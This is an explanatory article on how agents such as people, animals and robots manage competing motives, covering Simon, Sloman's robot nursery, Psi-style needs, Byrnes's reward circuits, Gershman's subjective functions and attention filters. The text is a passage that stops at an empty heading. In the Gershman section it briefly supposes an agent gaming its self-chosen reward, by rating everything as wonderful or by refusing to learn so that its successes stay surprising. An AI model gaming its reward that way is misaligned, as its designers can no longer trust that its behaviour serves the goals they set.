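# How minds and agents manage many competing motives

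## What an agent with many motives has to do

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, an animal or a robot. Most agents of any complexity need or want several things at once, but they have only one body and a limited capacity for thought. A driver on the way to work may be hungry, late, worried about a sick child and anxious not to hit the cyclist ahead. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) study how agents manage such competing motives. Since the 1960s, a succession of them have tried to explain it by describing, and sometimes building, systems that could do it.

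That line of work began as a response to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who argued in 1963 that computer programs did not think as people do. He named three features of human thought that programs lacked. It belongs to a process of growth and development, it begins in close association with emotions, and, like almost all human activity, it "serves not one but a multiplicity of motives at the same time". Herbert Simon replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). Simon had helped to found AI research and had written some of the programs in question, but he granted that Neisser had described the differences correctly. He left growth for another paper and set out to design a system that would meet the other two objections. He insisted that his subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers.

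The programs of the time looked single-minded because of how they were built. Simon illustrates this with a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. It repeats two smaller programs, one for walking the length of a block and one for crossing an intersection, until the walker arrives. The block-walking program consists of steps with the left foot and steps with the right, and every step serves the single goal of reaching the 1400 block. People, by contrast, can be interrupted by hunger, fear or a sudden movement. Even undisturbed, they serve several ends at once, as when a speaker tries to inform an audience and also watches their faces in the hope of pleasing them.

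Simon thought the fault was less fundamental than it looked. A program that does one thing at a time can still keep several goals in a queue. It can also test each option against several criteria, as chess programs already did when they evaluated moves for both the safety of their pieces and control of the centre. But queuing works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. That may be good enough in a mild environment, but not where some needs have deadlines, so Simon added a mechanism for interrupting the current activity. He linked this mechanism to emotion.

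### Explaining a mind by designing one

Simon sketched an architecture, meaning the parts of a mind or agent, what each does, and how they affect one another. Computer scientists often use the word for the lowest level of physical machinery, but Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, means something closer to the architecture of a building or a large organisation. Aaron Sloman is a philosopher who took up AI around 1969 and later led a group at the University of Birmingham that worked on these problems. He complained that most research dealt only with components such as vision or planning. How the components fit together matters as much. Two robots with identical eyesight and planning ability will behave quite differently if news of a fire can interrupt planning in one but not in the other.

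A motive specifies something to be brought about, maintained or prevented, and it tends to influence what the agent does. "Tends to" is essential because a motive that others override for years is still a motive. A goal is a motive with explicit content that the agent can store, compare with others and plan for. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) uses "motive" and "goal" interchangeably.

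Control is whatever settles what the agent does next, including what it thinks about next. Simon defines motivation similarly, as whatever controls attention at any given time. Sloman (1993) went further in *The mind as a control system*, arguing that it is more fruitful to regard the whole mind as a control system than as a computational one. Unlike a program that multiplies two numbers and stops, a control system has no point at which it is finished. It must also decide in time, because even a well-reasoned decision is a failure of control if it comes after the danger has struck.

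The method used with these ideas is usually called design-based. In the version that Beaudoin and colleagues set out, the researcher first studies the agent's environment and states the requirements the agent must meet there. The researcher then proposes designs, preferably more than one, and implements them in working programs or robots. The researcher checks each stage against the one before, including whether the program follows the design and whether the design meets the requirements, and then repeats the process. The aim is to explain how an agent can do something at all. Predicting what a particular person will do on a particular occasion may come later.

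Beaudoin and colleagues suggest asking of any theory of emotion whether it could serve as the design for a working system that explains behaviour. If it could not, they hold, the theory is incomplete or wrong. Nearly every theory in psychology is at least incomplete by that standard, but the test is useful because it shows where the gaps are. For instance, a programmer who tried to build a system from the theory that people attend to what matters most would still have to work out how the system could find out what matters most before it had attended to anything.

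A design that passes the test shows only that minds could work that way, and another design might work just as well. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) say in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* that they do not claim their architecture is part of the human mind. Sloman doubts that there is one right architecture, since evolution has produced many that succeed in different ways. He expects comparisons between designs to reveal trade-offs more often than a single best design. He also admits that his group's programs lagged far behind its speculations.

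A more awkward difficulty is that the requirements may not divide neatly into jobs for separate parts. Sloman mentions experiments in which simulated evolution produced neural networks that controlled robots successfully but that nobody could understand. If a capable agent can be like that, an intelligible diagram with one box for each requirement describes one way of building an agent, and we need further evidence that people, or good robots, are built that way.

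### What the design has to cope with

*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) gives the fullest early list of requirements, drawing on Simon's paper and Sloman's earlier writing. It presents them as facts about people that are easy to understand but hard to keep in mind. Each one counts against some otherwise attractive kind of design.

People have several motives that do not derive from a single higher goal. Someone may care about her health and about her friends without caring about either for the sake of the other. An agent with such motives cannot be built like Simon's walking program, in which every step serves a single top-level goal. Adding a second purpose is not enough either, as in a program that Beaudoin and Sloman discuss for crossing a four-lane road. That program had one long-term goal, reaching the other side, and one possible short-term goal,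 avoiding a car, which took priority whenever a collision threatened. With only two goals, its designers could set the priorities in advance. Independent motives also make plans harder to keep track of. When a goal lapses, the agent has to work out which of its planned actions served that goal, and then reconsider any other goals that depended on those actions.

An agent's capacity is limited both internally and externally. A person cannot assess and plan for many motives simultaneously, and she cannot be in two places at once. This rules out any design that weighs every motive thoroughly before acting. Simon gave two arguments for the internal limit. The first, from observation and experiment, is that people can attend to only a few things at a time. He put the number of familiar items that mental processes can affect within a tenth of a second at about seven. The second, from engineering,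 is that parts which work in parallel and depend on one another's results need a synchroniser, which has to work serially. This argument is weaker for parts that seldom need each other's results, and Simon himself allowed that the processes that detect trouble run more or less alongside the main activity. It is more persuasive for planning, since two plans for the same pair of hands can hardly be made independently.

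An agent with many motives also has to ration its thinking. It must decide which of several incompatible motives to adopt and which of them to think about first. Beaudoin and Sloman contrast this with Prolog, a programming language that works through its goals in the order it finds them and cannot, without added mechanisms, skip a goal because it would take too long.

New demands must be able to interrupt whatever the agent is doing or thinking. Most planning programs of the period failed to meet this requirement, because they produced a solution only if they ran to the end. Beaudoin and Sloman point instead to "anytime algorithms", whose answers improve the longer they run and which can give a usable answer whenever they are stopped. But an agent that gives way to every new demand is no better off, since people cannot function properly under continual interruption. The agent therefore needs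 an internal standard for when an interruption is justified, and it has to apply it without using up the attention the standard is meant to protect.

An agent's knowledge is always incomplete, which limits what it can predict. A usable plan therefore leaves some movements unspecified until the agent can perceive what is needed. The agent also has to keep checking whether the facts behind the plan still hold. It may find that an action did not have its intended effect, or that the goal has already been met some other way.

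Finally, things happen that the agent does not control, some of them too fast for it to reason about, so it cannot rely on a planner that assumes the world stands still during planning. Critics of AI planning had been making this point since about 1986. Philip Agre and David Chapman built a program, Pengi, that played a fast arcade game without constructing any plans, by choosing among immediate responses to what it perceived. Beaudoin and Sloman agree that quick reactions are necessary but argue that they are not enough, because people cannot always solve problems instantly and something has to put many independent motives in order when they pile up. In their view, the agent must be able to watch its surroundings while it acts and thinks. They call this arrangement coarse-grained parallelism, in which a few large processes run side by side, though each may work largely in sequence internally.

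Later statements of the requirements are similar. Beaudoin and colleagues add that an autonomous agent generates its own top-level motives, and that the world is not necessarily friendly to them. Outside the Birmingham group, Bryson (2001), in an MIT doctoral thesis, defined a complex agent as one that must arbitrate between potentially conflicting goals or behaviours.

The requirement of independent motives is the contentious one, and Beaudoin and Sloman assert it more than they argue for it. A critic can always propose a further goal, such as survival or happiness, that stands above the rest. The other four requirements hold whether or not there is such a goal. An agent with a single top goal would still have limited capacity and incomplete knowledge, in a world that changes while it thinks. Beaudoin and Sloman acknowledge that interactions among the subgoals of one goal call for some of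 the same complexity. Much of the machinery may therefore be necessary whether or not an agent must have several top-level motives.

### The robot nursery

Beaudoin and Sloman make the requirements concrete by describing a nursery for robot babies. An immobile machine outside the nursery, called the "nursemaid", does the planning. Simple mobile robots called nannies patrol the play areas, report problems and carry out orders. The babies wander about and can fall into the ditches around the edge, run out of charge, fall ill or be injured by other babies, some of which become violent when overcrowded. There is one recharge point, and an infirmary that can reasonably hold three babies at a time and cures them only when a nanny is present.

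Although there are many robots, the design is for a single mind. The nannies serve as the nursemaid's eyes and hands, so their limitations are also the nursemaid's. An ordinary nanny carries one baby at a time. It can see through fences but not through walls, it cannot talk to other nannies, and its own battery runs down faster under a load. The nursemaid's beliefs about the nursery are always somewhat out of date. In one scenario, the nursemaid is deciding how to help a baby with a low battery when it infers that another baby is missing, and it has to break off to organise a search. In 1991 the design was still a proposal and Beaudoin was still writing the program, so the nursery described the problem but did not yet show that any design could solve it.

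Three motives in this nursery will serve as a running example.

| Motive | Importance (out of 10) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Get the first baby away from the ditch | 9 | two minutes left |
| Recharge the second baby's battery | 8 | ten minutes left |
| Treat the third baby's injury | 5 | no deadline, but slowly worsening |

The numbers and the worsening injury are invented for illustration. In Beaudoin and Sloman's scenario, the signals have intensities of 3, 4 and 5. Importance is how much it matters to the agent that a motive is satisfied. Urgency is how the consequences of leaving it unsatisfied depend on time. The first two babies are safe up to a certain time and then lost, while the third gets a little worse with every minute of delay.

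Some simple designs fail even in this small case. A nursemaid that spends three minutes working out the best order for all three tasks will lose the first baby while it is still planning. One that handles problems in the order they arrive will lose the same baby if the report of the injury came first and the trip to the infirmary takes more than two minutes.

It is less clear that the nursery needs many motives. Beaudoin and Sloman count the disposition to care for each baby as a separate source of motives, yet they also describe the nursemaid's role as assuring the well-being of as many babies as possible, which sounds very like one aim. In a single-objective design, every choice is meant to maximise one quantity. The designer might score each possible state of the nursery, with a set number of points for every healthy baby and fewer for an injured one. For each order it could send, the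 nursemaid would multiply the score of every possible result by its probability and add up the products. It would then send the order with the highest total. In a version that learns, the nursemaid would receive a scalar reward, a single number at each step, and training would push it towards whatever behaviour makes the sum of those numbers largest. One quantity can reflect any number of concerns, so this design differs from the single-goal program that Neisser complained about. The ditch, the battery and the injury would all count towards the same total. The design does require a common scale, on which a given risk of losing the second baby is equivalent to some definite amount of harm to the third. A many-motive design can keep the motives separate, without a common scale, but it then needs some other mechanism to settle which of them the nursemaid acts on.

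## Giving the agent its motives

Neither design for the nursery explains where the agent's motives come from. A designer told the single-objective version to count healthy babies, and somebody wrote the three motives into the table. A working nursemaid would have to produce most of its motives while running, since nobody can list in advance every baby that will wander towards a ditch.

The simplest source of a motive is a sensed need. A nanny detects that its battery is low and acquires the motive of recharging. Acquiring that motive at the first lost percentage point would be wasteful, so many designs add a drive, a signal that grows as the charge falls and produces a new motive only when it passes a threshold. Other motives derive from goals the agent already has. To treat the third baby's injury, the nursemaid must get the baby to the infirmary, which requires freeing a nanny. Agents can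 also copy motives from one another, as when a child who has ignored a toy all morning wants it once another child picks it up.

A designer can also install motive generators, mechanisms that produce new motives when they detect certain conditions. The simplest ones work like reflexes but produce a motive instead of a movement. For example, the sight of a baby near a ditch creates a motive to move the baby away, and the agent can then postpone that motive or act on a stronger one instead.

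An agent cannot derive all its goals from other goals, because a chain of derived goals has to start with one that the agent did not derive. Most of the disagreement is about these starting goals, particularly whether every one of them has to involve a reward.

Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz distinguished fact sensors from need sensors in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005). A fact sensor supplies information that other processes may use for any purpose, or not at all. A need sensor's function is to start or adjust behaviour that tends to meet a need. Suppose a nanny's gauge reads 12 per cent. If the gauge only writes that number into memory, where the planner may or may not consult it, it is a fact sensor. If the reading also sets up a tendency to head for the recharge point, the gauge is working as a need sensor. Both kinds of sensor can supply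 the same information, but they differ in how it affects the rest of the system, so a nanny with only fact sensors could know the exact charge of every baby and still let them all run flat.

### Motives without rewards

In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), Sloman argued that some motives exist only because of how the agent is built. A mechanism detects something and creates a motive, and the agent neither expects nor receives a reward for acting on it. Sloman was rejecting the natural assumption that an agent always wants things because of what it gets out of them. On that assumption, a child copies an adult because copying has brought praise or because success is pleasant.

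His example is a simple machine that perceives events and stores descriptions of them. A generator copies some of these descriptions into the machine's store of desires, so that a record of something that happened becomes a goal. A planner looks for a way to achieve it, the machine tries the plan, and other mechanisms record the result.

Suppose one of the robot babies works like this and sees a ball roll under a fence. A description of the event goes into its memory and is then copied into its desires. The baby has pushed balls before, so it plans to push this one, but the ball hits a post. It now has a record that a push from that angle fails. After a few hundred such episodes, the baby would know a good deal about balls, fences and its own arms. It would learn this as a side effect of trying to get balls under fences, without ever predicting that it would enjoy the result or receiving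 a signal of pleasure when it succeeded.

The baby can learn without a hidden reward, because telling success from failure only requires comparing what happened with the stored description. The baby uses any mismatch to correct its beliefs about what pushes do, not to decide how much to want balls under fences.

This seems right as an argument about what is possible, and it refutes the claim that an agent must have rewards to have motives. A defender of reward can reply that evolution would have kept such a mechanism only because animals that had it learned more and left more offspring, and that this benefit is itself a reward. Sloman answers that selection explains why the mechanism exists but plays no part in how it operates. The animal doesn't represent those benefits and gets no signal when they arrive. A reward, in both the everyday and the technical sense, changes what an agent does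 later in its own life. Sloman was equally unconvinced by the suggestion that satisfying any motive counts as its reward. That would make "all motives aim at reward" true by definition, and it wouldn't help a designer decide what to build.

The example does not show whether animals have such motives. The best evidence that they do comes from play. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes experiments by Chu and Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. In one, pencils were attached to a wall, some within easy reach and some that the children had to jump for. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get it tended to jump. In a similar task, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child who was told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed the spiral.

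The children adopted goals that served no further purpose, as Sloman would expect. Gershman explains the same behaviour by a special kind of reward, pleasant surprise. The two accounts predict different behaviour once there is nothing left to learn from an activity. An agent that pursued surprise would turn to something else, while Sloman's machine might go on copying, because the benefit of its copying mechanism explains why the mechanism exists but does not control what it does. Children do get bored, which is evidence against the simplest copying machine. But a machine that generated no goals from familiar events would also move on, without any reward, so boredom is consistent with both accounts.

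### Needs, urges and modulators

In the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, an agent has a handful of built-in needs, including energy, physical integrity, certainty, competence and the company of others. Each has a set point, the level at which the need counts as satisfied. When the actual level departs from the set point, the agent registers an urge, which is this tradition's name for a drive. The agent learns from experience how to respond. When an event reduces an urge, a pleasure signal strengthens the agent's memory of the situation and of the actions that led there. The next time the urge returns, the agent can adopt that situation as a goal. A built-in urge such as hunger can thus lead to a learned goal, such as visiting a particular bush where the agent has found food. Psi combines need sensors of the kind that Sloman and his co-authors describe with the reward-based learning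 that Sloman thought an agent could sometimes do without.

The other distinctive part is a set of modulators, general settings such as arousal that affect how the agent perceives, thinks and acts. A frightened agent looking for food plans in less detail than a calm one. Dörner's group ran Psi as a simulated robot that had to keep itself supplied on an island. Joscha Bach developed the theory into MicroPsi, a software framework for simulated agents, and OpenPsi grew out of the same work.

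In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) adapt OpenPsi to agents that mostly act by making remarks, searching or staying silent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) They replace bodily needs with competence, reduction of uncertainty, affiliation, affinity with the user, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The agent tries to keep each of these within a target band, much as a body regulates its temperature, rather than maximise it. If it maximised nurturing, for example, it would never stop offering the user care.

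The strength of an urge is *u* = *ω* · *φ*(*t* − *n*), where *t* is the target for a need, *n* its present level and *ω* its importance. (The paper calls *n* a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is a level.) The function *φ* is curved, so that a large gap produces a disproportionately stronger urge than a small one. If *φ* is a standard S-shaped curve centred on a gap of 0.5, with a steepness of 10, a gap of 0.2 gives 0.047 and a gap of 0.7 gives 0.88. A gap three and a half times as large therefore produces an urge almost nineteen times as strong. A need above its target produces almost no urge, so the caretaker stops fussing but isn't driven to neglect.

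Six modulators are then computed from the needs and urges:

| Modulator | What it adjusts | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | pleasant or unpleasant tone | balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
| Arousal | speed and readiness to act | sum of all the urges |
| Dominance | approach or avoidance | expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | detail against speed | overall urge minus urgency |
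| Focus | how firmly the agent keeps to its current goals | strength and urgency of the leading goal |
| Exteroception | attention outwards or inwards | needs the outside world can meet, relative to those it cannot |

This happens before the agent interprets the user's latest message, so it can interpret the same remark differently in different states. In one example, a distressed student opens a session with an agent acting as a meditation guide. The agent's needs for nurturing, affinity and competence move far from their targets, its arousal rises, and it turns its attention outwards. It considers actions such as mirroring the student's words, suggesting a resource or staying silent, and chooses to express empathy and then guide the student's breathing. In another example, a user asks a research assistant for the literature on memory and sleep. The request is vague, so the need to reduce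 uncertainty dominates, and the assistant asks a question before searching.

Mikeda and Goertzel criticise an earlier conversational system for reducing its motivation to a single number. Their own design keeps the needs separate for longer, but it also gives each candidate action one total score, the sum of weighted terms for the different goals. A strong objection can reduce a goal's term to zero, which is supposed to give concerns about safety or legitimacy something like a veto. But the objection cancels only that goal's term, so an illegitimate action could still be chosen because it serves the other goals, unless the designer entered the same objection under each of them.

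The two conversational agents are illustrations, and Mikeda and Goertzel describe their work as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system. They have not tested whether these needs produce better conversation than a well-written prompt, and they leave open which modulators the design should have and how to represent legitimacy. The simulations of Dörner and Bach show that agents with needs and urges can run, but a robot that looks for supplies on an island is weak evidence about an agent that has to sense whether a stranger feels understood. A sensor for affiliation is harder to build than a battery gauge because it has to infer the state of a relationship from text, and its mistakes affect every later stage.

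### Innate circuits that supply reward

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives reward a much larger role in his theory of the brain. His *Big picture of motivation* (2022, revised 2026), part of a series on AI modelled on the brain, divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts life with no knowledge and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and contains the innate drives.

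Genes can't specify a circuit that responds favourably to the idea of going to McDonald's, because the brain has to learn what McDonald's is. The Steering Subsystem's innate circuits therefore can't interpret the Learning Subsystem's thoughts directly. Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, each trained to anticipate one signal that the innate circuits can process, such as a sweet taste. When someone thinks "I'm going to eat candy right now", the predictor for sweetness responds to the thought alone. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and so on to rate the thought as good or bad, a rating he calls valence. A thought with good valence persists and may control behaviour, while one with bad valence gives way to another thought. Over time, a hungry person learns to want lunch at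 McDonald's explicitly, and planning then leads them to walk to the bus.

The innate circuits can also overrule what the brain has learned. In one experiment, rats learned that a cue meant an unpleasantly salty taste. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats approached the cue at once, although it had never led to anything they liked. On Byrnes's account, the learned estimate still predicted something bad, but the Steering Subsystem overrode that estimate, without any new learning about the cue, because it received a prediction of salt while a need sensor showed that the body was short of salt.

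Byrnes extends the theory to the loftiest motives. A hunger striker may feel that the desire to eat is a mere urge, while the desire for freedom comes from reason. Byrnes holds that both come from innate drives, which pull in different directions. If someone explains that freedom matters because it leads to something else, one can ask why that matters, and keep asking until the answer is that something simply feels good or bad. He argues that if programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, a program that learns to play games, to zero, it will make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

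The regress argument shows that some motives must be basic, but not that they must take the form of a reward. MuZero does nothing useful without reward because its designers gave it no other source of motives, whereas Sloman's machine has another source. Byrnes cites findings in rodents that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus orchestrate aggression and others orchestrate parenting. These findings don't show whether the parenting cells reward thoughts of caring for pups or create the motive directly, as a motive generator would.

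In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes the competent behaviour of brains entirely to reinforcement learning (learning from reward), but that of today's large language models largely to imitation, which turns observations into behaviour. He adds in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that this kind of imitation is unlike anything in biology. The objection, at least as it stands, does not apply to Sloman's machine, which turns observations into desires and still has to work out by trial how to fulfil them. Byrnes would still look for a reward behind the machine's wish to copy, whereas Sloman saw no need for one.

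Byrnes presents the model as his own current belief, and many evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex starts without knowledge. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he describes his account of social instincts as hypotheses that still need experimental data. This leaves a large gap in the model, because the hunger striker's love of freedom would have to come from those instincts.

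### Agents that set their own objectives

The innate drives Byrnes describes stay much the same throughout life, but people also take up goals that no obvious drive requires. Gershman mentions a man who holds the record for most pubs visited, at 46,495. To explain such goals, Gershman proposes that an agent has a "subjective function", a rule for choosing what to pursue that depends on the agent's own current state.

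The agent first picks a goal, and its reward is then 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The goal's value, *V*, is the total reward the agent can really expect, with later rewards counting for less. The agent has only an estimate of this, *V̂*. At each step it experiences a prediction error, the amount by which things have turned out better or worse than it estimated. Gershman suggests that it should choose goals by the total prediction error it can expect. When he adds up the errors, the intermediate estimates cancel out and leave a simple result:

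*U* = *V* − *V̂*

Suppose a robot baby can chase a ball it always catches, climb a fence that is far too high, or open a gate that is easier than it looks. *V* and *V̂* are both 0.9 for the ball and both 0 for the fence, so *U* is 0 for each. For the gate, *V* is 0.6 but *V̂*, the baby's estimate, is only 0.2, so *U* is 0.4 and the baby tries the gate. Once it has learned how the gate works, *V̂* rises to 0.6 and *U* falls to 0, so the gate no longer attracts it. The baby cannot calculate *U* directly because it does not know *V*, so it has to learn which sorts of goal tend to turn out better than it expected.

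Gershman judges such rules by whether they lead an agent to a wide range of goals, move it to a new goal soon after it succeeds, reuse calculations it already makes, work under different ways of describing its state, and resist self-deception. Self-deception is a risk because an agent that chooses its own rewards might rate everything as wonderful and do nothing more. Under his rule, it would gain nothing by this, since an agent that already expects the best is never pleasantly surprised. The agent could instead refuse to learn, so that every success remained a surprise. Gershman replies that slow learning would reduce the value it actually obtains, and he mixes some ordinary value into the rule: *αV* + (1 − *α*)*U*, with *α* between 0 and 1. This safeguard is weak when *α* is close to 0, because a goal then stays attractive indefinitely if its estimated value never reaches its actual value.

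The theory fits a good deal of evidence about people, for example that they prefer tasks they are improving at and that they get used to good fortune. But Gershman fits it to results that were already known, and he says it is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. The agent chooses its own goals, but the designer supplies the rule for choosing them. Gershman acknowledges that any such two-level agent can be rewritten as an ordinary one-level agent with a more elaborate description of its state. He defends the two levels on the grounds that an agent has much less to consider once it has chosen a goal, and that people seem to work this way.

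### Missing, outdated and exhausted motives

A designer who has chosen a source of motives can still end up with the wrong set. Suppose the nursemaid has generators for ditches, batteries and injuries but none for overcrowding. It will keep carrying injured babies to the infirmary and never thin out the crowd that makes them violent, unless its planner works out the cause. Animals have similar gaps. People need oxygen but mainly sense a build-up of carbon dioxide, so a room full of nitrogen can kill them without making them feel short of breath.

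An agent's designer would soon notice if some motives were missing. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes counts curiosity among the innate drives that are plausibly essential to general intelligence, and an agent without it might never learn enough to be useful. He places kindness to friends among the human drives that intelligence may not require. An agent without kindness could therefore pass every test of competence, and its designer might notice the omission only when a situation called for kindness.

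Adding the motive later may not fully repair the damage. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, propose that an agent's built-in directives shape how it organises what it learns, so two agents with identical experience but different directives would organise their knowledge differently. If so, an agent that acquired curiosity or kindness late would already have organised its knowledge around its older concerns. They report no implemented system, so this is still a conjecture.

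Motives can also persist after they stop being useful. Gershman points out that an agent that simply maximises value will stay at the end of a maze forever if the end is rewarding and the game does not stop. His rule removes the attraction once the agent has learned to expect the reward. In the Psi family, an urge fades when the need returns to its target, but a learned goal can persist after the world changes. For example, the agent may go back to a bush that no longer bears fruit. Sloman's generators are more prone to this problem because the basic mechanism does not check whether the motives it produces are still useful.

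An agent may also run out of things to pursue. In *la VIDA*, Addison imagines a robot butler called Alfred that is separated from its client family at sea and ends up on a deserted island. Its battery is full and everything works, but there is no rubbish to collect, no laundry and no floor to vacuum. Addison gives Alfred a personality, values and roles that come with drives, such as a housekeeper's drive to maintain order. Alfred ranks possible goals by how well they suit this profile and by how useful they are. Each goal also has an urgency that grows while Alfred neglects it and returns to zero when Alfred selects it. This keeps Alfred busy, but one might want urgency to depend on need. Cleaning becomes more urgent the longer Alfred leaves it, even if nothing has become dirty.

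Addison compared this version with one that lacked the motivational system, averaging the usefulness of the goals each achieved over 100 runs of up to seven goals. The motivated version did better overall, but it also had more goals available. The simpler version worked in the family home, where it could only clean, maintain itself and recharge. The motivated one worked on the island, where it could also cook, farm and explore. These extra goals, whose usefulness Addison had set by hand, might account for the whole difference. She calls the results far from conclusive and suggests further trials with randomly generated starting values. Alfred also never had to invent a goal, since Addison had already written all six into its library.

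## Deciding which motives get attention

Addison's robot Alfred had only six goals, so it could rank them all whenever it needed a new one to pursue. An agent that keeps generating motives may have far more, and thinking about a motive takes time even if the agent decides to do nothing about it. If the nursemaid needs five seconds to assess each report from a nanny and twelve reports arrive in a minute, it will spend the whole minute assessing them and send no orders.

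*Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) uses the term "cognitive overload" for when an agent has so many goals under consideration that searching and bookkeeping crowd out everything else. Because goals interact, the work grows faster than the number of goals. Three tasks can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. An agent also often acquires a goal long before it can act on it. If a warehouse robot accepts an order on Monday for collection on Thursday, any time it spends planning for that order on Tuesday is probably wasted.

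Something therefore has to hold most motives back before deliberation starts. Sloman and his colleagues proposed using two kinds of measure, a careful one for motives the agent is already thinking about and a much cruder one for deciding which motives it thinks about at all.

### Importance, urgency, cost and opportunity

Beaudoin and Sloman list four things that deliberation may need to assess. The first is importance, which can be derived or underived. Catching a bus has derived importance for someone who needs it to get to a job interview. If a taxi would do just as well, catching the bus matters little, even if the interview matters a lot. Something has underived importance if it matters to the agent for its own sake, such as a friend's happiness or a political ideal.

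Urgency also comes in two forms. Terminal urgency is how little time remains before it is too late to satisfy the motive. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency describes how delay affects how well the agent can satisfy the motive, as when a student loses five marks for each day an essay is late. In the nursery, the ditch and the battery have terminal urgency and the injury has gradual urgency.

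Urgency doesn't always increase with time. A gardener who misses the season for planting seeds has no reason to hurry until the next one. In other cases, delay changes the probability of a loss but not its size. For example, the longer a bicycle stands unlocked, the more likely someone is to steal it. A designer might therefore have to represent several things, not just the time left.

A goal's cost is the resources it would use up, including the agent's own thinking. Someone may give up the idea of a complicated holiday because planning it would take too many evenings. An opportunity is a situation that lowers the cost. A person walking past a pharmacy can collect a prescription without a special trip, so it makes sense to do that now even if other errands matter more.

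The agent does not need to assess all four every time. If a baby is at the edge of a ditch, the nursemaid should not stop to estimate how long the planning will take. Beaudoin and Sloman therefore want the process that schedules deliberation to run alongside assessment, so it can stop the assessment once a partial result is enough to act on.

### Insistence and the attention filter

A motive's insistence is a quick, rough estimate of its importance and urgency. Deliberation considers the motive only if its insistence passes a variable threshold, called the attention filter. A parent chatting at a party turns round when her child screams, before she has judged whether anything is wrong. Because the estimate is rough, she may respond to a scream about a lost toy but not notice a child quietly choking in the next room.

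Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of someone in love, whose thoughts of the other person tend to interrupt their other thoughts. A demanding enough task can keep those thoughts out. But a desire can get through even after the person has considered and rejected it, because its insistence does not depend on that decision. Sloman's group called this "perturbance" when it persists.

Insistence has to be quick to compute, or the filter would use up the attention it protects. In the nursery, the nannies do most of the computing with simple rules. When a baby is near a ditch, for example, the intensity of the nanny's signal is inversely proportional to the baby's distance from the edge. The rule leaves out direction, so a baby half a metre away and crawling to safety produces a stronger signal than one a metre away and heading for the ditch. A designer could add direction, but the rule would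 then take longer to compute and would still leave out something else, such as whether a nanny is already on the way. Sloman described such mechanisms as "fast but stupid" and accepted that they would make errors.

To see how a filter treats the three motives in the running example, suppose that insistence is importance divided by minutes left. That gives 9 / 2 = 4.5 for the ditch and 8 / 10 = 0.8 for the battery. The injury has no deadline, so the designer has to choose a value for it, say 0.5.

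| Motive | Insistence now | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 4.5 | interrupts | interrupts | blocked for 12 seconds |
| Battery | 0.8 | interrupts | blocked for 2 minutes | blocked for 8 minutes 24 seconds |
| Injury | 0.5 | interrupts | blocked indefinitely | blocked indefinitely |

With a threshold of 1, only the ditch motive interrupts at first. The battery motive interrupts two minutes later, when eight minutes remain and 8 / 8 = 1. Until then, the nursemaid can give its full attention to the first baby, which can only be saved within those two minutes. With a threshold of 0.4, all three motives interrupt at once, and the nursemaid has to use some of that time to sort them out.

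With the threshold at 5, the nanny at first misses even the ditch. Its insistence reaches 5 after 12 seconds, which is too late because the rescue takes 110 seconds and only 108 remain. If the nanny computes the insistence only once, when it first sees the baby, the warning never reaches the threshold.

The rule also has faults that changing the threshold would not fix. It counts the minutes until the battery runs out, not until the nursemaid has to act. With a threshold of 1 and a nine-minute trip to the recharge point, the battery therefore interrupts a minute too late. The injury's insistence stays at 0.5 however bad the injury becomes. And a trivial motive with an importance of 1 and six seconds left would have an insistence of 10, more than twice that of the ditch.

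### How filter errors show in behaviour

A filter can let in a motive that isn't worth the interruption, or keep out one that is. If the threshold is too low, Norman's warehouse robot keeps interrupting an urgent order to think about tidying. Even if it decides every time to continue with the order, and an observer never sees it tidy, the interruptions make the order take too long. If the threshold is too high, the robot leaves everything except its current task until the last minute, and may keep tidying while an important order falls due.

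A high threshold can also hide a conflict between goals. If the robot's current actions will make another goal impossible to achieve, but the filter keeps that goal out, the robot cannot take the conflict into account. It discovers the problem only when it turns to the second goal, which it can no longer achieve.

A faulty filter can be hard to identify from behaviour alone. A nursemaid that does nothing about a low battery may have too high a threshold, may have no generator for that motive, or may have considered the problem and decided that the battery could wait. Distinguishing these cases requires looking inside the nursemaid to see whether the motive existed and whether it reached deliberation.

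Which error is worse depends on the environment. *GRUE* (Gordon, 2005), a doctoral thesis on characters for computer games, contrasts office work, most of which can safely wait a while, with firefighting, where a delay may kill someone. An office worker can therefore use a fairly high threshold, while a firefighter has to accept more false alarms.

The best threshold also changes with what the agent is doing. Beaudoin and Sloman propose raising it when the current task is important and urgent. This protects a rescue from distractions, but it also makes the nursemaid most likely to miss one emergency while dealing with another.

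### Whether motives fit on one scale

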